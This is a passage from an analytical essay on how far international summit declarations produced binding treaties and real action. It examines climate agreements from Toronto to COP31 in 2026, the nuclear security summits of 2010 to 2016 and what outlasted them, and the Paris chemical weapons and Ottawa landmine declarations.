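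The proposal for a convention did much better. Within three months, Canada had sent the statement to the United Nations and announced that legal experts would meet the following February to discuss a convention (UN General Assembly, *Letter dated 21 September 1988 from the Permanent Representative of Canada*, 1988).

The November 1989 conference in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, had a similar outcome. More than 70 countries attended, this time with ministers. The White House (1989) announced that the United States agreed with other industrial nations on stabilising CO2 as soon as possible and considered it timely to investigate numerical targets. Many industrial countries wanted a deadline of 2000, but the declaration recorded this only as their own view. When a member of the British Parliament asked how much the agreement would reduce Britain's emissions, a minister replied that it was for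 stabilisation "as a first step" (UK Parliament, 1989). He also welcomed a unanimous commitment to negotiate a framework convention early. Governments kept that commitment by opening formal talks in 1991, even though the 1990 world climate conference had again called for stabilisation without amounts or dates, according to ADB's *Second World Climate Conference Final Conference Statement*.

Governments did not always keep their promises about procedure, though. In March 1989, 24 governments signed the *Declaration of The Hague* (1989), which called for a new international authority that could act on the atmosphere even without unanimous agreement. The declaration ends by stating that it is not eligible for registration as a treaty, so its signatories could make a bold proposal at little risk. They never created the authority, and climate conferences still need consensus for almost every decision.

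The 1992 convention is binding and obliges its parties to report their emissions and adopt climate policies. But it states the return of emissions to 1990 levels only as an aim, largely because the United States refused a firm target. By 1997 the Government of Canada was admitting that "the current process is not enough". American emissions in 2000 were roughly 15 percent above their 1990 level. Emissions from industrial countries as a group were slightly below their 1990 level, mainly because the economies of the former Soviet bloc had collapsed.

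But the convention also required its parties to review whether their commitments were adequate. At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, they decided that the commitments were inadequate and adopted the Berlin Mandate, which gave them until 1997 to negotiate targets. They met that deadline in Kyoto.

The main cause of the Kyoto Protocol's later trouble was the agreement in the Berlin Mandate that developing countries would take on no new commitments. China and India would not have accepted the mandate otherwise, but in July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty on those terms. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

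On paper, Kyoto had stronger enforcement than most environmental treaties. A country that exceeded its limit would have to make up the excess plus 30 percent in the next period, and would lose the right to sell emission permits. A country with a limit of 94 units that emitted 118 would owe about 31 units. The penalty applied only to countries that stayed in the protocol and accepted another target.

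Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut emissions to 6 percent below 1990 levels, but its emissions rose far above that level. In December 2011 the government gave notice that it was withdrawing, saying that compliance would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, about two weeks before the target period ended, and Canada faced no penalty.

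All 36 countries that completed Kyoto's first period complied, though nine of them needed to buy credits or permits from abroad. This is the selection effect again, since the countries that expected the most difficulty had left or never joined, and the former Soviet bloc had limits well above its actual emissions. Kyoto did have one lasting result in the European Union, which built its carbon market partly to meet its target and kept the market afterwards. Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. So few countries ratified the amendment for that period that it took legal effect only on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

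### How the Copenhagen pledges became the design of Paris

Governments went to Copenhagen in 2009 hoping to agree on what would follow the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period. In the last hours, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the core of a short accord. A few countries objected, so the conference "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it, and many observers considered the summit a failure.

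The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 set a shared goal of keeping warming below 2 °C and asked each country to name its own target for 2020. Seventy-three countries did, including China, India and the United States, none of which had a binding target under Kyoto. A year later, in Cancun, the parties to the convention brought these pledges into their official process and agreed on regular reports and international reviews.

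The pledges also changed what governments could negotiate. In Berlin, developing countries had insisted that only industrial countries take on targets. In Durban in 2011, with their own pledges already on record, they agreed to negotiate, by 2015, a text with legal force that would apply to every country. They might have done so without Copenhagen, because China had become the world's largest emitter and an agreement that exempted it made little sense. But Copenhagen gave them a model that large emitters had already accepted.

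The Paris Agreement is a treaty that creates binding duties. Each party must submit a target that it "intends to achieve", replace it every five years, pursue domestic measures towards it and report on progress, but the party does not have to reach the target. A committee of experts deals with parties that neglect their procedural duties, but it cannot punish them.

American law helps to explain this mixture. On the final day of the talks, American officials noticed that the draft said rich countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets. That binding duty would probably have required the Senate's consent, which Barack Obama had no hope of getting. The organisers changed the word to "should" and treated the change as a technical correction. Obama could then join on his own authority. AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) explains that he relied on the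 1992 convention, which the Senate had approved unanimously. The convention's aim for 2000 had achieved little, but the convention itself made it legally easier for the United States to join Paris 24 years later.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that parties to the Paris Agreement are not free to set any target they like and must make serious efforts to reach the one they choose. This narrowed the freedom the treaty had seemed to leave them. Advisory opinions are themselves non-binding, but national courts may draw on this one.

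### Whether countries met their pledges for 2020

Kuramochi, den Elzen and colleagues (2020) assessed the G20's pledges for 2020 in *Global emissions trends and G20 status and outlook*, part of UNEP's emissions gap report for that year. Counting the EU and Britain as one member, they found that 13 members had pledges. Eight were on course to meet theirs with policies already in place, even without the pandemic: Australia, Brazil, China, the EU and Britain, India, Japan, Russia and South Africa. Canada, Indonesia, Mexico, South Korea and the United States were likely to miss theirs, or might. Together, the group was on course to do better than it had promised.

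The United States was the only country for which the pandemic changed whether it met its pledge. It had pledged to cut emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level, and in 2019 they were about 13 percent below it. Estimates of the fall in 2020 alone range from 10 to 16 percent, so the United States met its pledge largely because people stopped travelling. Kuramochi and colleagues attribute the American decline over the preceding decade to a shift from coal to gas and renewables. Congress had refused to pass the climate law that the pledge anticipated.

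The recession that began in 2008 also helped the EU meet its Copenhagen pledge. The EU had decided in 2007 to cut its emissions by 20 percent from 1990 levels by 2020, and it later made this target its pledge. By 2009, after a year of deep recession, its emissions were already about 17 percent below 1990 levels, so the pledge required further cuts of only about three percentage points. Emissions kept falling as the economy recovered, and by 2019 they were about 25 percent below 1990 levels.

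Other pledges required even less. When Russia promised to cut its emissions to 15 to 25 percent below the 1990 level, they had already fallen by about a third, so it could meet the pledge and still emit at least a tenth more than it did in 2009. China promised to cut CO2 per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 percent from the 2005 level. This required much cleaner growth but still allowed total emissions to rise a great deal. If an economy triples in size while its emissions per unit of output fall by 45 percent, its total emissions rise by 65 percent.

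This explains how the G20 could exceed its promises while world emissions reached a record. Emissions, excluding those from changes in land use such as deforestation, grew by 1.4 percent a year from 2010 to 2019. Kuramochi and colleagues also warn that countries on course to meet their targets have not necessarily done more than countries that are missing theirs.

A later peer-reviewed study, *Revisiting Copenhagen climate mitigation targets* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024), reached a less favourable conclusion. It tracked the CO2 emissions of 34 countries and found that 12 missed their targets, including Spain, Portugal and Japan. Another seven met their targets at home but relied on imports that increased emissions elsewhere. This group included France and Poland, according to *Most countries are struggling to meet climate pledges from 2009* (2024). The remaining 15, including Germany,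 Britain and the United States, met their targets without this problem.

Some of the difference between the two assessments comes from how the researchers counted. Spain and Portugal can miss their national targets while the EU as a whole meets its joint one. Japan may be a different case, because whether it kept its promise depends on which pledge is counted. It first pledged a 25 percent cut from 1990 levels. In 2013, after the Fukushima accident had led it to shut down its reactors, it replaced that pledge with a 3.8 percent cut from 2005 levels. A government can also revise a treaty target, but it normally needs the other parties' agreement.

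Tsinghua University (2024) reports that the successful countries mostly produced more clean energy, moved away from coal and used energy more efficiently. Efficiency also improved in many of the other countries, but population and consumption grew faster. These findings don't show how much the pledges contributed, because neither assessment estimates what emissions would have been without them.

### Withdrawals from Kyoto, Paris and the convention

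Leaving a treaty takes longer than ignoring a declaration. Under the Paris Agreement, no party could give notice of withdrawal until three years after the treaty took effect, and then it had to wait another year. Donald Trump announced the first American withdrawal in June 2017, but it took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. Joe Biden brought the country back within four months. The waiting period therefore kept the United States formally in the agreement for almost all of Trump's first term.

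By 2025 the three-year restriction no longer applied. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect on 27 January 2026, one year after the UN received the notice, according to Anews' *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect* (2026). In January 2026 he also announced that the United States would leave the framework convention, which no country has done before. OKDIARIO's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027* reports that the UN has since received formal notice and that this exit takes effect on 27 February 2027.

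The second exit is likely to be harder to reverse, because only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. A future president would have to rejoin the convention first, and lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 consent would still suffice. Jean Galbraith, a treaty expert at the University of Pennsylvania, described the convention to AP as "the gateway to the preeminent international forum for combatting climate change".

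Legal duties did little to restrain the United States while it was preparing to leave. The convention requires parties to submit emissions inventories, but the Environmental Protection Agency withheld the American data for the first time, according to Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026). The country was still a party to both treaties when its 2025 inventory fell due, and it faced no penalty. Reporting is also binding under Paris, so this weakens the idea that a government that rejects the targets will still follow binding procedures.

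No other country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. Even Argentina has stayed, although its president, Javier Milei, shares many of Trump's views (The Brussels Times, *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter*, 2026). One reason may be that membership requires so little. A government that dislikes climate policy can submit a weak target and avoid the diplomatic damage of leaving. Canada could not do this under the Kyoto Protocol, which gave it a fixed target and a penalty for missing it.

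### Antalya and the latest projections

The thirty-first climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026 without an overarching political agreement. The hosts had proposed a text called the Antalya Pact. According to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*, the final draft reaffirmed the 1.5 °C goal and called for electricity to supply 35 percent of the world's final energy use by 2035, but it did not recognise the need to move away from fossil fuels. Governments had agreed to such a move in Dubai three years earlier.

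Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others refused the COP31 text. The EU said the text risked backtracking on earlier pledges. But sources in the Turkish presidency, which had its own reputation to protect, told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and the EU had then objected to provisions on trade (*COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*).

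If the EU's explanation is right, it supports Shaffer and Pollack's view that governments bargain hard over non-binding texts when they expect others to cite them later. A weak pact would have had no legal force, but any government that disliked the Dubai wording could have cited the pact as the more recent consensus.

The treaty bodies continued their work. At COP31, countries adopted 46 decisions under the convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. These included a work programme on finance and rules for carbon markets. Countries had much less success with emissions. Talks on a programme for cutting them ended without a decision after Saudi Arabia and Russia objected, according to an Indian think tank quoted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on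 key issues* (2026).

A month before the conference, UNEP had published its latest emissions gap report. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives its main figures. The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Warming would reach 2.8 °C by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6 °C if countries kept their latest pledges in full and made similar efforts afterwards.

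Full compliance with the pledges would therefore prevent only about 0.2 °C of warming. The path with the smallest overshoot of 1.5 °C requires a 45 percent cut in emissions by 2035, and the pledges add up to a cut of 11 to 15 percent. Weak pledges account for more of this shortfall than countries' failure to keep them.

The gap between pledges and policies also appears to have narrowed since the previous report, but mostly because UNEP replaced the American pledge with current American policies in its calculation, so a country can make global compliance look better by abandoning its pledge. The outlook has worsened since Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025) reported a range of 2.3 to 2.5 °C if countries carried out their plans in full. A co-author of the new report attributed the change to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track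 For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

In preliminary figures for 2026, researchers expect CO2 from fossil fuels to fall by 0.4 percent, to 38.2 billion tonnes, but total CO2 to rise because of fires and deforestation. dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026) reports that they link the fall mainly to lower oil use, probably a result of the Iran war. Like the fall in 2020, it is weak evidence about the effects of policy.

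### Whether the declarations helped or delayed

Defenders of the process can point out that each agreement drew heavily on earlier ones. The convention supplied the annual conferences, the duty to report and the legal basis on which American presidents joined the Paris Agreement, while Copenhagen supplied the national pledges and the temperature goal. More recently, the parties agreed in Antalya to move the Adaptation Fund, which began under Kyoto, to the Paris Agreement alone.

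There has also been some progress on emissions. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projections put warming this century at roughly 3 to 3.5 °C. HeadTopics' *Emisiones globales de CO2 suben en 2026 pese al descenso del petróleo* (2026) reports that CO2 emissions grew by an average of 0.3 percent a year from 2016 to 2025, compared with 1.7 percent in the previous decade. But solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became much cheaper in those years, partly because of German subsidies and Chinese industrial policy. The climate agreements may have encouraged those policies, but nobody can say by how much.

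Critics point to the total, which the same article puts at 51 percent above its 1990 level. They argue that each new text let governments announce a goal and leave their successors to meet it. The Toronto goal was for 2005, Kyoto's period ended in 2012, the Copenhagen pledges were for 2020, and the current targets are for 2030 and 2035. The delay adds to warming because CO2 stays in the atmosphere for so long. UNEP estimates that, at current rates, every five years of emissions raise peak warming by about 0.1 °C.

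The critics are right about the result, but the declarations caused the delay only if governments would otherwise have done more, and there is little evidence that they would have. The US Senate had rejected Kyoto's terms before negotiators finished the text, and Canada left when its target became expensive. Stricter treaties in those years would probably have had fewer members, and it is hard to see why the countries outside them would have cut emissions faster.

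A better version of the criticism is that the search for universal agreement crowded out smaller deals. A group of willing countries could have set common rules for steel or cars and charged a tariff on imports from outsiders, much as the ozone treaty restricted trade with non-members. The climate declarations did not prevent this, but most governments put their diplomatic effort into a process that any determined minority could block. The EU did not begin charging for the carbon emitted in making some imports until 2026.

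## Nuclear security: what remained after the summits ended in 2016

The nuclear security summits, which Barack Obama began in 2010, brought together about fifty governments and asked each for its own promise, whereas climate conferences need the consent of almost every government in the world. The summits dealt mainly with the danger that terrorists might steal the material for a nuclear bomb. The last one was held in 2016, so there are now ten years of evidence about what outlasted the meetings.

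A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Laura Holgate, who led the American preparations for the summits, writes in a chapter of Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2018) that terrorists almost certainly could not make either material, because production takes a large and expensive industry. She adds that a group that got hold of enough could probably build a crude device using public information, so the best defence is to guard the material or get rid of it. More than 50 countries once held some, often as fuel for research reactors that the United States or the Soviet Union had promoted. Governments regarded protecting it as their own business, and no international inspectors checked that protection.

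The leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. In 2010 they aimed to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. At the deadline, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, pointed out that there was still no global requirement for how secure the material should be. Without one, nobody could say whether the leaders had met their goal.

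### Communiqués, house gifts and gift baskets

Each summit produced a communiqué that required every participant's agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* describes the recommendations in these texts as voluntary and subject to caveats. The communiqués reaffirmed broad aims and encouraged governments to ratify treaties or reduce their stocks.

Governments also brought individual pledges, which diplomats called house gifts. In 2010 Canada, Chile and Ukraine promised to give up highly enriched uranium, and Mexico promised to convert its research reactor to a fuel useless for bombs. These pledges didn't require other governments to agree, and many were easy to check.

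From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, known as gift baskets. Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last nuclear security summit* counts 27 countries that promised in 2016 to guard against theft or sabotage by insiders, and 29 that made a pledge on cyber security. In the most demanding gift basket, from 2014, countries promised to write the main security guidelines of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear body, into their national rules. This would make voluntary guidance binding under domestic law without a new treaty.

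Reluctant governments could not weaken the joint pledges known as "gift baskets", but they could decline to join them. In 2014, many countries with large amounts of nuclear material had not joined the most important ones. China and India joined the pledge on IAEA guidelines in 2016.

The summits also created deadlines. Every two years a president or prime minister had to tell the others what had happened since the last summit, and officials who wanted a reactor converted could use that date to press other ministries. The dates of some removals fit this account. Ukraine and Mexico got rid of their last highly enriched uranium in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit, and Argentina did so in April 2016, the month the last summit ended. Governments may only have timed the final step to coincide with a summit, but even that suggests the summits mattered to them.

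### What governments did, and who counted it

A year after the first summit, governments had completed about 60 percent of their national pledges, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported, citing a count by the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security. Twenty-nine countries had made more than 50 pledges. The Center cited Chile and Serbia as countries that had cleared out their uranium since the summit, but Chile's had left a few weeks before it.

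Kutchesfahani and colleagues counted more than 935 national commitments by the end of the summits, or about 18 per country. They relied mainly on governments' own progress reports, which varied a great deal because governments had rejected a common form. They also sent drafts to the embassies for comment. Some entries are substantial, such as Australia's closure of a reactor that ran on highly enriched uranium, but Argentina's list of progress includes hosting a planning meeting for the next summit. Kutchesfahani and colleagues recorded who signed each gift basket but did not track whether the signatories carried it out.

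Removals of uranium are better evidence because they are completed actions rather than stated intentions. Eleven countries gave up all their highly enriched uranium between April 2010 and April 2016, and three more followed by August 2017. South America, Southeast Asia, and Central and Eastern Europe no longer had any. Other counts differ slightly, partly because some ignore stocks of less than a kilogram. Obama told the last summit that the participants had removed or secured more than 3.8 tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, enough for about 150 weapons.

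### What would have happened anyway

American programmes had been removing and guarding weapons-usable nuclear material in the former Soviet Union since the early 1990s, and they expanded worldwide after the September 2001 attacks. When the summits began in April 2010, officials already knew where much of the material was and how to ship it. About 22 countries still had weapons-usable material in 2018, down from more than 50. Only 14 countries removed all their weapons-usable uranium after the summits began, so at least half of the decline probably came earlier.

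Serbia, Austria, Uzbekistan and Jamaica, four of the eleven countries that cleared their uranium during the summit years, never took part in a summit. Russia shut down its last plutonium production reactor in the week of the 2010 meeting, but it had agreed with the United States in the 1990s to end this production. IAEA teams that review a country's nuclear security at its request made 48 visits from 1996 to 2009 and 27 from 2010 to 2016, an increase from about three and a half a year to only about four.

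However, the removal programmes needed the owners' consent, which the summits could help secure. Holgate argues that the remaining work required decisions by leaders, because it meant closing facilities or abandoning established technology. Ukraine is probably the best example. It had kept its uranium for years before promising, at the first summit, to give it up by the second. Some of that uranium had been at a research institute in Kharkiv, which Russian forces shelled in 2022. It had been removed by then, and the end of the summits had not reversed that.

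### How far the summits sped up the treaty

The 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material mainly covered civilian material in transit between countries. In July 2005, well before the first summit, its parties adopted an amendment that extended it to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use and storage. Parties to the amended convention must follow twelve principles of protection and make more offences punishable under national law.

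The amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties to the original convention. Nicaragua's ratification, the 102nd, met that threshold a week after the last summit, according to the IAEA's *Key Nuclear Security Agreement to Enter Into Force on 8 May*. The leaders had encouraged ratification in their communiqués, and many had promised it individually.

Kutchesfahani and colleagues describe a five-fold increase in ratifications between 2009 and 2016. That makes the summits look more effective than they were, because the starting figure was small and the period includes more than a year before the first summit. The yearly rate gives a better idea of the change. (The figures below combine their totals with the IAEA's count.)

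| Period | Ratifications | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2005 to March 2010 | 34 | About 7 |
| April 2010 to April 2016 | 68 | About 11 |
| April 2016 to mid-2018 | 14 | About 6 |

The ratification rate rose by about half. At the earlier rate, the amendment would not have reached the 102 ratifications it needed until about the middle of 2019. If the summits caused the whole increase, they brought the amendment into force about three years sooner.

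The summits may not have caused all of the rise in ratifications. Ratifications of a demanding treaty often start slowly, because parliaments have to pass new laws first. The United States hosted the first summit but did not ratify until July 2015, after Congress had changed the criminal law. Kees Nederlof, a former Dutch ambassador for nuclear security, wrote in the same volume as Holgate that the amendment had in effect created a new treaty, and that this explained why countries took so long.

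Summit participants accounted for only about 30 of the 82 ratifications between April 2010 and mid-2018, but far fewer participants than other parties to the original convention had yet to ratify. About 86 percent of those remaining participants ratified in that period, compared with roughly 60 percent of the other parties. Participants had larger nuclear industries on average, and so had more reason to ratify even without the summits. On the other hand, Neakrase (2026), in *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, credits the summits with encouraging non-participants too. The rate of ratification also fell once the meetings stopped, though it might have fallen anyway, since the countries that had still not ratified were probably the least interested. A gain of one to three years seems a fair estimate.

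As in the ozone case, the leaders' promises worked through an existing treaty. The treaty requires little proof of compliance. Each party must tell the IAEA which laws it has passed to carry out the convention, but Nederlof reports that few parties to the original version had done even this. The amended version has no inspections.

### Russia and the military stockpiles

The amended convention does not cover military material, which makes up most of the world's weapons-usable material. The summits made little progress on it either. Fewer than ten countries have such stocks, and they wanted to keep the details secret. Holgate adds that countries without nuclear weapons never explained precisely what they expected from the countries that have them. In 2016 an attempt to declare whole regions free of highly enriched uranium also failed, because some governments wanted to keep the option of using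 it in naval reactors or even for energy.

The summits therefore achieved most where states had to give up little. Many research reactors could run on safer fuel, and the United States was often willing to help pay for the change. Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Security Summits Welcoming Strangers Bearing Gifts* asked whether individual pledges would lead to sustained effort or mainly collect the "low-hanging fruit". Downs and colleagues raised the same concern about treaties. Still, even an easy removal of nuclear material can be valuable, because a thief needs only one badly guarded building.

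Russia, which has the largest stock of nuclear material, took part in the first three summits but pulled out of the preparations for the fourth, held in 2016. It had annexed Crimea in 2014, and its government complained that the United States was claiming a privileged role. The Global Summitry Project's *Improving Nuclear Security* (2021) lists the consequences of the withdrawal among the main challenges for the 2016 meeting, along with the remaining "hard cases" of securing and reducing material. Russia's absence left the other leaders with less influence over its stock. According to Holgate, Russia went on to undermine anything that could be seen as a legacy of the summits.

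### What survived without the leaders

In 2016 the participants approved action plans for five bodies, including the United Nations, the IAEA and Interpol, to continue the summits' work. They also set up the Nuclear Security Contact Group so that the senior officials who had prepared the summits could keep meeting. Countries that had never attended a summit could also join. Canada led the group first, then Jordan.

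Neakrase reports that the Contact Group struggled to keep senior officials involved and became dormant during the pandemic. One of the five bodies, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, has also stopped work. The United States and Russia founded it in 2006, and it had grown to 89 members when it paused after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), an American organisation that campaigns for nuclear security, the United States and Romania organised a replacement, but Russia, China and India do not belong to it.

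The IAEA's conferences on nuclear security have lasted better, but states do not routinely make pledges at them as they did at the summits. American diplomats tried to introduce that practice at the ministers' meeting in December 2016 and mostly failed. In Holgate's account, the governments that had been most active at the summits were the ones that now argued over money, military material and disarmament. At the summits they had left disarmament to other forums. She rejects the explanation that the effort failed because the IAEA has more members, around 170 compared with about 50 at the summits.

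In 2024 ministers at the IAEA conference failed for the first time to agree on a declaration. More than 70 countries supported a statement by the conference's two presidents instead.

Several gift baskets survive as IAEA information circulars. A circular here is a published statement that any member of the agency can endorse, including countries that were never invited to a summit. Most have attracted few new supporters since 2016. Neakrase finds three of the original ones still active, and each has a government that takes responsibility for it:

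- Belgium and the United States lead the work on insiders, and more than 50 countries sent participants to a symposium in March 2024.
- Britain leads cooperation on transport security.
- Norway leads the effort to reduce the use of highly enriched uranium.

Two circulars from 2024 on security and nuclear energy each have at least 25 supporters. Gift baskets have therefore continued on a small scale since the summits ended, mainly where a government has kept organising meetings.

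Funding is less secure because governments can stop voluntary contributions whenever they like. The IAEA's nuclear security office gained status and funding from summit pledges, as The Foreign Service Journal (2026) notes. Voluntary contributions to its nuclear security fund rose from about €18 million in 2011 to €47.5 million in 2016, while nuclear security funding in the agency's regular budget rose only from €4.1 million to €5.4 million.

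The convention has provided the most dependable meetings. It required a review conference five years after the amendment took effect. The parties held it in 2022, a year late, and agreed by consensus on a substantial final document only weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. The convention guaranteed only that first review. Roth explains in *ICYMI* that later ones depend on whether the parties want them, and a majority has asked for another in 2027.

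### Progress slowed, and then some of it reversed

Since 2012, NTI has published an index that scores countries from 0 to 100 on their nuclear security. It uses public information, such as laws, treaty membership and stocks of material, so it measures rules better than what guards and managers do every day. NTI is also not neutral, since Holgate worked there after the summits. But the index's successive editions are the best available record of the trend.

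Progress had begun to slow before the leaders stopped meeting. Seven countries gave up their weapons-usable material in the two years before the 2014 index, but NTI (2016) found that only one, Uzbekistan, did so in the next two years. This fits the idea that governments did the easier work first. The earlier slowdown also makes it harder to attribute the later one entirely to the end of the summits.

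Holgate (2020), in *The 2020 NTI Nuclear Security Index*, reported that improvement had slowed significantly after substantial gains between 2012 and 2018, and linked the slowdown to the end of the summits. In the 2023 edition, NTI found the first decline. The median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points, and eight of them, including Britain, France, India and Russia, had increased their stocks. But NTI also found that poorer countries without such material were improving, and that ten of them had ratified the amended convention since 2020.

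In the latest edition, from September 2026, scores fell sharply for the United States and Russia, which together hold 79 percent of the world's weapons-usable material. SBS's *미·러 핵 안보 급격히 악화…북한·이란 최하위권* (2026) reports that the American score fell from 76 to 66, the largest drop NTI has recorded for any country, and that Russia's fell by 7 points to 47. Russia has also produced about 4,000 kilograms of new weapons-usable material since 2023, roughly as much as Obama said the summit countries had removed or secured.

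These declines have causes that a continued series of summits might not have prevented. NTI (2026) attributes the American one mainly to the reduced independence of the country's nuclear regulator, which followed a series of orders from the White House. Both countries have also suspended international cooperation. (NTI recalculates earlier scores for each new edition, as Gulf News' *UAE jumps to fourth globally in nuclear security ranking* (2026) shows, so comparing the originally published numbers can mislead.)

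NTI also identifies 12 countries, including the United Arab Emirates, that are still improving their own security and helping others. Forty-seven countries have yet to ratify the amended convention. The convention's review conference in 2027 and the IAEA's next ministerial conference in 2028 are now the main scheduled occasions for new pledges, and neither requires a head of government to attend.

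## Other declarations compared: which became treaties, which lasted and which lapsed

People cite ozone and climate in almost every argument about summit declarations, and they remember these cases because of how they turned out. An explanation based only on memorable outcomes can be wrong even if it is convincing.

Studying only the declarations that led to treaties can't show whether a feature they share, such as a deadline for negotiations, made a difference. Suppose governments adopt 100 declarations, 20 of them lead to treaties, and 16 of those 20 set a deadline. A researcher who studies only those 20 might conclude that deadlines work. But if 64 of the other 80 also set a deadline, the share is 80 percent in both groups, so declarations with deadlines were no more likely to lead to treaties than those without.

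Political scientists have made this mistake. In 1990 Barbara Geddes examined the belief that poor countries grow faster when their governments repress trade unions. Scholars had based it on a few fast-growing economies, such as South Korea and Taiwan. When Geddes added other developing countries, the connection largely disappeared, because many slow-growing countries had repressed their unions too.

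Adding failures to the comparison helps, but those failures also tend to be famous, because most summit texts lapse without anyone writing about them.

### Chemical weapons: a declaration late in a long negotiation

In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris to discuss chemical weapons, which Iraq had used repeatedly in its war with Iran. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war but let states make and keep them. In the final declaration, reproduced in *Letter dated 27 January 1989 from the Representative of France* (Morel, 1989), the participants promised not to use chemical weapons and called on the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, to conclude a complete ban "at the earliest date". Four years later, governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention.

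The talks in Geneva had begun in 1968, however, so the declaration came near the end of the process. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) described the negotiations while they were still going on. Negotiators had agreed on the structure of a draft in 1984. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted Western demands on verification that it had long resisted, and negotiators then settled large parts of the draft.

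At first the declaration hardly sped up the negotiations. The negotiators replaced three working groups with five, but in 1989 they made no significant progress on the main political disputes, such as the order in which states would destroy their stocks. Many delegations were disappointed after the hopes raised in Paris. In September the American government reportedly decided to seek a right to keep producing chemical weapons after the treaty took effect, although it did not press the point in Geneva.

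SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), from a Swedish peace research institute, attributes the final agreement to other events. In their own talks from 1986 to 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged data on their stockpiles and committed to verified destruction. The United States also agreed to end its new weapons programme. The Gulf War of 1991 then raised fears that Iraq would use gas again. Negotiators finished the text in September 1992.

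As a direct result of the Paris meeting, eleven states joined the Geneva Protocol, and many declared for the first time that they had no chemical weapons. But the participants reached consensus partly by leaving things out. They had agreed beforehand not to put Iraq on trial, and the declaration does not name it. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Views Libya Crisis as Fading* (1989) reported that Arab governments wanted to link chemical disarmament to Israel's nuclear weapons and threatened not to sign. They gave way in Paris, but the dispute returned when the treaty opened for signature in January 1993. Most Arab states then held back from signing, according to The Independent's *States sign ban on chemical weapons*.

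Support from industry probably mattered more than the declaration. Chemical companies feared that inspectors would expose their trade secrets, but at a conference in Canberra in September 1989, representatives of the world's chemical industry jointly backed a ban for the first time. Bernauer thought this would make ratification easier because it removed a likely source of opposition in national parliaments.

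The convention goes much further than the declaration. Each party had to declare its stocks within 30 days and destroy them within ten years, with up to five more in exceptional cases. Inspectors monitor the destruction and visit civilian chemical plants. Any party can demand an inspection of another party, which may not refuse. The treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined.

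By December 2025 the convention had 193 parties, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. Governments finished destroying the declared stockpiles in 2023, eleven years after the latest deadline the treaty allowed its original parties. Inspectors found that Syria had used chemical weapons several times after joining in 2013. The treaty's record is still among the best in disarmament, despite the delay and Syria's violations.

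### Landmines: a treaty in fourteen months, without the largest armies

The ban on anti-personnel landmines is a much better example of a declaration that became law. A 1980 protocol restricted these mines but did not ban them, and a review in 1995 and 1996 improved it only modestly. Canada then invited governments that wanted stricter rules to a conference in Ottawa in October 1996.

Fifty states endorsed the Ottawa Declaration, in which they sought a binding ban as early as possible and agreed to meet again in June 1997, in Belgium. *Letter dated 16 October 1996 from the Representative and Ambassador of Canada* (Moher, 1996) reproduces the declaration and the chairman's action plan. Only the chairman's plan set a tighter schedule, under which Austria would write a first draft and ministers would meet in Canada by December 1997 to sign a treaty.

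Some participants had not wanted that deadline. The United States, one of the fifty, refused to accept a formal date, according to the Wilson Center, an American research institute. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the conference by announcing one anyway.

Lawson (1997), a Canadian official who worked on the campaign, explains that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council stood aside at first because they preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, where any member could block a decision. Canada and its partners worked closely with campaign groups and kept the talks outside that body. In June 1997, 97 states signed a second declaration in Brussels, committing themselves to final negotiations in Oslo and a signing in Ottawa. Britain and France joined after elections in which campaigners had made landmines an issue.

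The Arms Control Association reported that the United States took full part only in the last round, in Oslo, where the other governments overwhelmingly rejected its amendments. Accepting the amendments might have brought in the world's most powerful army, but would have weakened the ban. In December, 122 countries signed, according to *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026).

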